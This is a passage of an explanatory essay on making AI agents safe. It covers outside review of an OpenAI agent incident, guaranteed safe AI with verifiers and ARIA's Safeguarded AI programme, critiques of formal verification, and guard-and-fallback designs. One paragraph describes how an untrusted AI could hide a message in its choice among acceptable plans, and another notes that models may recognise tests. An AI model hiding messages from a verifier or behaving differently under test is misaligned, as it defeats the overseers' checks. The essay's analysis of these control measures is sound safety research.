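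Another objection is that OpenAI controlled the evidence. It limited the outside investigation to one week of an episode that lasted about two months, and allowed the researchers into its offices for only a few days. They could not examine how well the safeguards had worked. Greenblatt nevertheless praised the company for handing over the agents' unedited reasoning, and METR took no payment, but OpenAI could have refused to cooperate. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, complains that the company can run thousands of agents without a licence or any outside oversight. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman, wants to require companies to report such incidents, because otherwise nobody can tell how common they are. METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder, and proposes that independent researchers investigate the worst ones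 or at least review the companies' own findings.

The developers' argument is most convincing for training and testing, where one layer can be a network with no connection to the internet. Like the interlocks that AECL added to the Therac-25, that barrier does not depend on the software behaving well or on a monitor understanding it, although engineers can still configure it wrongly, as they did in the September incident. Once people use an agent for ordinary work, it needs access to websites, files and passwords. OpenAI states that it then relies more on alignment and on controls around the model. The main evidence for alignment comes from tests that the model may recognise as tests.

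## Two proposals for systems that cannot be proved safe directly

Nobody can specify everything a general-purpose agent should do, and a test may not show how the agent will behave in other situations, but engineers can still try to control the effects of its outputs. Under a proposal called guaranteed safe AI, a separate program must check a proof that the result of an AI system's output will be acceptable before anyone acts on that output. Dependability engineers, who specialise in making systems fail rarely and safely, would instead surround the AI with simpler equipment that can overrule it, without proving the AI itself safe.

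### A model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a system with three parts besides the AI. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then shows that, if the world behaves as the model describes, the outputs meet the specification. The 17 researchers behind the proposal include Clark Barrett, who had helped to verify the ACAS Xu networks.

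The ten ACAS Xu properties covered only what a network advised, so aircraft could still collide even if the network satisfied all of them. With a world model, engineers can state a requirement about the outcome, such as "the aircraft stay 500 feet apart". The AI can remain a black box if the verifier examines only its output.

Each part can be weak or strong, and Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options:

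| Part | Weakest | In between | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Level 0: none | Level 3: a model of causes and probabilities that human experts have fully audited | Level 5: none needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Specification | Level 0: none | Level 3: hand-written rules for a few properties that are easy to formalise | Level 7: everything that people might want, in all contexts |
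| Verifier | Level 0: no quantitative guarantee | Level 5: automated attacks that also use the AI's internal states | Level 10: a sound bound on the chance of failure, with a proof short enough for people to check |

They think a strong guarantee requires a verifier at level 8 or above, where engineers at least know how much of the system's behaviour they have not covered.

### A battery on a power grid

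The programme often uses power grid control as an example. Dalrymple (2025), in *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*, suggests requirements such as always keeping a certain number of minutes of backup power. In an invented example, an AI system sells electricity from a large battery that must always hold at least 10 megawatt-hours (MWh), enough to supply hospitals with 40 megawatts for 15 minutes.

```
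World model:    charge in an hour = charge now − energy sold − shortfall
                the shortfall is between 0 and 15 MWh
Specification:  the charge never falls below 10 MWh
AI's plan:      the charge is now 40 MWh; sell 12 MWh in the next hour
Proof:          40 − 12 − 15 = 13, which is at least 10
```

The shortfall is the demand that other power stations fail to meet. The proof covers every shortfall in the range, however it is spread over the hour. If the AI proposed to sell 16 MWh, the worst case would leave only 9 MWh, and the verifier would reject the plan.

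The model has to include every shortfall that can occur and may include some that cannot, but it does not predict which one will occur. Engineers call this a sound over-approximation. The operator loses business because it has to hold back 15 MWh even if the shortfall is usually 2 MWh.

The proof assumes that the battery's meter is accurate, that the battery delivers what it should, and that the shortfall stays within the range. A power station that fails on a cold evening might cause a shortfall of 20 MWh. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for such errors. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε in each step, a plan that is safe in the model is safe in reality for n steps with a probability of at least:

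```
(1 − ε)ⁿ
```

If the shortfall leaves the range in one hour out of 10,000, the guaranteed chance of staying within it is 99.8 percent for a day but only 42 percent for a year. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest verifying short periods, monitoring whether the world still fits the model, and keeping a trustworthy backup ready to take over.

A real grid has far too many variables for subtraction. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for a British research programme, proposes using neural certificates. Such a certificate can be a function that assigns a number to every state of the grid. If all permitted starting states have numbers below 1, all dangerous states have numbers above 1, and the number never rises while the controller is running, then the grid cannot move from a permitted start to a dangerous state. An AI system searches for a suitable function, and a small trusted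 program checks that it meets these three conditions. Checking is much easier than searching, but if the controller is a neural network, the program still has to prove that the network never makes the number rise.

An untrusted AI might also hide a message in a plan that passes the check. If 1,024 plans are acceptable, its choice among them can carry 10 bits of information. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Ammann's defence of the approach, suggests also requiring a proof that the plan is the only acceptable one. The AI can then communicate at most one bit, by answering or declining to answer.

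### ARIA's change of plan

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, is spending £59 million on the Safeguarded AI programme, which began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. ARIA originally planned to build languages and tools for models and proofs, pay £18 million for machine learning that would use them, and demonstrate the result in areas such as energy networks. It hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should act on the world only through a "gatekeeper" built this way.

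In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the £18 million machine-learning project shortly before applications closed. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He thought ordinary AI development would soon supply most of the skills the project was meant to create. ARIA moved the money to the tools. Nora Ammann, who has since succeeded Dalrymple as director, says the plan also changed because timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

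ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* reports that the agency dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity its priority, but let the first round finish. One first-round team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. ARIA also lists 22 theory projects, seven of them closed, which together are supposed to produce a dissertation-length definition of the languages for models, specifications and proofs. ARIA now invites teams to build, in eight-week cycles, security software with machine-checked proofs while another team attacks the results.

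So far the programme has mainly produced theory, tools and models of particular industries, not a guaranteed AI controller running on a grid. ARIA attributes its change of plan to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyber defence, rather than to the difficulty of modelling the physical world. But world models are also easiest to build for software, because designers define how a computer should behave. Grids still need guaranteed controllers. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex*, a project on coordinating small energy users and suppliers, states that the lack of safety guarantees prevents the industry from adopting controllers that learn.

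### Cells, brains and misleading photographs

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that such guarantees will fail for the dangers that matter most. He starts from the premise that a proof applies to symbols, not to the world. Engineers formally checked software for the Perseverance Mars lander but proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only a fifth of the risk.

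Dalrymple and colleagues proposed an AI that verifies whether a DNA sequence is safe to manufacture. Dickson replies that predicting exactly what a new virus does to a person would require simulating the virus and the body over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes the same objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, and likens the proposal to a request for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

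Even a perfect simulator would need data on the initial state of whatever it simulates. In 2024, after years of work, scientists at Google published a map of about a millionth of a human brain, which took up 1.4 petabytes (1.4 million gigabytes). Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that physics alone is not enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on the state of human cells. They propose to infer that state from data and allow for the uncertainty. Dickson objects that collecting such data is often the hardest part of modelling.

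Some harms are also hard to define. A genuine photograph can mislead people if someone presents it out of context, so a rule against false statements would not catch it. A reader's comment on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* gives the example of a programmer who may be able to prove that a program behaves as intended, but not that its harmless-looking requests will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database. The proof would need a model of every system the program might contact. Proving that an AI agent on the internet is safe poses the same problem on a larger scale.

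Dickson expected AI to help with proofs, but not soon with models and specifications. The prediction about proofs has held up well, as Claude's proofs for 123 libraries show. The one about models and specifications is less certain, though AI is still worse at inferring what software should do than at proving a stated rule.

### Bounds instead of certainty

Dickson thinks his opponents are promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replies that the specification can include a probability, such as a limit on the chance of a harmful outcome. Ammann adds that a model can be sound without being exact, so it does not need complete data about the starting conditions. For example, the battery proof does not require knowing what any household will do in the next hour.

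Ammann applies this idea to viruses. To show that a virus cannot infect people, scientists would compare each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells, and model whether the pair could let the virus in. Each comparison would only need to model a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius, rather than a whole body. The test would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, because they also have to enter cells. Ammann admits that her full plan for protection against dangerous DNA is beyond present abilities. The test also doesn't cover other routes, such as inserting a sequence directly into a cell's DNA, which Dickson mentions.

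Dalrymple and colleagues would model human behaviour as a set of possible actions instead of predicting one. This works if the system can tolerate every action in the set. A power grid can cope with any household's choices because the choices of thousands of households average out. The approach is harder to apply to a chatbot that might manipulate its user. One reader of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone could construct a sound over-approximation of human psychology. If the model allows for every possible reaction to a sentence, the verifier will reject nearly every sentence.

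Ammann largely concedes this. She does not consider the approach promising for chatbots, and recommends it for grids, supply chains and other areas that scientists understand well. Many narrow products could together cover much of the economy. That is a reasonable defence of the research, but it limits the claim, because a company could not use the approach to sell an agent that does whatever its users ask.

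Another critic, commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, welcomes monitoring during use but says a real guarantee would make it pointless. The battery example suggests that monitoring would still be useful, because the guarantee there assumes a shortfall of at most 15 MWh, and only a monitor can show whether that is still true.

### Overruling an unproved component

Bloomfield and Rushby call guaranteed safe AI speculative. They also doubt that anyone can currently understand a learned component well enough to show that it has no dangerous faults. They would accept that it may fail and use a guard, a simpler component that checks its actions and intervenes when one is unsafe. Engineers can verify the guard by conventional methods. For example, an AI system may fly a drone freely inside a permitted block of airspace. An ordinary navigation system detects when the drone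 is about to leave, and an ordinary guidance system turns it back.

The guard has to act while the fallback can still work. Suppose the grid battery has a gas plant behind it, which takes five minutes to start and can then cover any shortfall. Until it starts, the shortfall can drain up to 1 MWh from the battery each minute. The guard follows this rule:

```
every minute:
  if charge − proposed sale − 1 ≥ 15:   allow the sale
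  otherwise:                            sell nothing, start the gas plant
```

The 15 MWh threshold is the 10 MWh reserve plus 5 MWh for the start-up. If the guard allows a sale, the battery will still hold at least 15 MWh a minute later, so the guard can still switch then. If the guard refuses, the battery holds at least 15 MWh now, and the start-up uses at most 5 MWh. Provided the battery begins with at least 15 MWh, its charge therefore never falls below 10 MWh, whatever the AI proposes.

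This also answers part of Dickson's complaint that guarantees would cover only short periods. The guard checks one minute ahead, but the protection continues for as long as its assumptions hold. Ammann describes a more general version, the black-box simplex architecture, in which the verifier checks only that the backup controller could still recover the system.

The design needs a safe fallback. The Darlington reactors could shut down, which was safe in every accident on the list. A self-driving car cannot safely switch off its controller on a motorway, so its backup must be able to steer and brake.

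### When the guard has to see

The battery's guard uses a meter reading and the drone's uses a position, but a car's guard needs the locations of pedestrians, which usually only a learned perception system can supply. If that system misses a pedestrian, the planner may steer towards them because the space appears empty, and the guard will approve the plan because it relies on the same faulty data. Even if engineers have proved that the guard never permits a collision with a detected object, the proof doesn't cover pedestrians the system has missed.

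A guard with its own simple radar avoids this dependence, but it can identify much less of the scene. Bloomfield and Rushby imagine a car that correctly identifies a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency system detects only an obstacle and slams on the brakes. Braking also helps in only some accidents. One American study sorted human drivers' crashes into 37 categories, and tests by the American Automobile Association found that automatic emergency braking did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at intersections.

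Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest adding a safety layer between the main system and the conventional emergency braking system. This layer would also use learned perception, but perhaps with different sensors and a simpler task, such as keeping clear of all objects without identifying them. It might change lanes early to avoid the box. Nobody has to trust it completely, because it is meant to make emergency braking rare. The final guarantee still comes from the emergency braking system and covers only the hazards that system can detect.

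Sometimes engineers can change the task instead. An automated shuttle bus on its own closed track does not need to recognise cyclists.

### Two layers that fail together

If neither layer can be fully assured, a developer may still hope that they fail at different times. Suppose that the main system and the safety system each miss a hazard once in 10,000 encounters. If their failures are independent, both miss the same hazard once in 100 million encounters:

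```
0.0001 × 0.0001 = 0.00000001
```

Now suppose that both have trouble only when a low sun shines into the cameras, which happens in one encounter in 1,000. In that light, each misses one hazard in ten, and otherwise neither misses any. Each still fails once in 10,000 encounters overall, so separate tests would give the same results as before. But the chance that both fail is now:

```
0.001 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001
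```

That is one encounter in 100,000, or 1,000 times the rate the developer calculated. If the systems always failed together, the rate would be one in 10,000, and the second layer would add no protection.

Bloomfield and Rushby see no practical way to confirm that two such systems fail independently, and no strong reason to expect that they do, because some scenes are hard for any system. Engineers can establish more modest claims. For example, by the rule of three, 300,000 encounters without a joint failure would support a joint failure rate below one in 100,000, provided enough of those encounters occur in low sun.

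Independence matters less if the backup is well assured, because the two layers cannot both fail more often than the better one does. If engineers can show that the backup misses no more than one hazard in a million, including those that the AI finds hard, then the two together also miss no more than one in a million, even if the AI misses every hazard.

### The four conditions again

The classical workflow needed hazards that engineers can list, a specification they can write, an environment with bounds, and a system that stays as the reviewers saw it. Each proposal restores some of these conditions:

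| Condition | Guaranteed safe AI | Guards and fallbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards can be listed | Unmet: the proof covers only effects that the model and specification include | Partly restored: a guard can respond to a low battery whatever the cause, but not to a hazard it cannot detect |
| Engineers can write a specification | Restored in narrow, well-understood domains | Restored if a simple limit is enough, as with a block of airspace |
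| The environment has bounds | Assumed in the model; a monitor may notice when the assumption fails | Restored if simple sensors can measure what matters, unmet if the guard relies on learned perception |
| The system stays the same | Largely restored: the same verifier can check a new AI's plans | Largely restored: the guard can stay the same when the AI changes |

The last row shows the clearest gain. Engineers can replace the battery-management AI every month without repeating the proof about the gas plant. They would still have to check that the new AI cannot interfere with the guard and does not trigger the fallback so often that the operators switch the guard off.

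The proposals also overlap. Dalrymple and colleagues want a monitor and a backup, and ARIA plans to certify some controllers together with both. A guard relies on a small world model, such as the rule that the gas plant starts within five minutes. Guaranteed safe AI can allow more ambitious plans because its verifier can analyze their consequences in detail, but this requires a detailed and accurate world model. A guard can work with a less detailed model, but its interventions are cruder.
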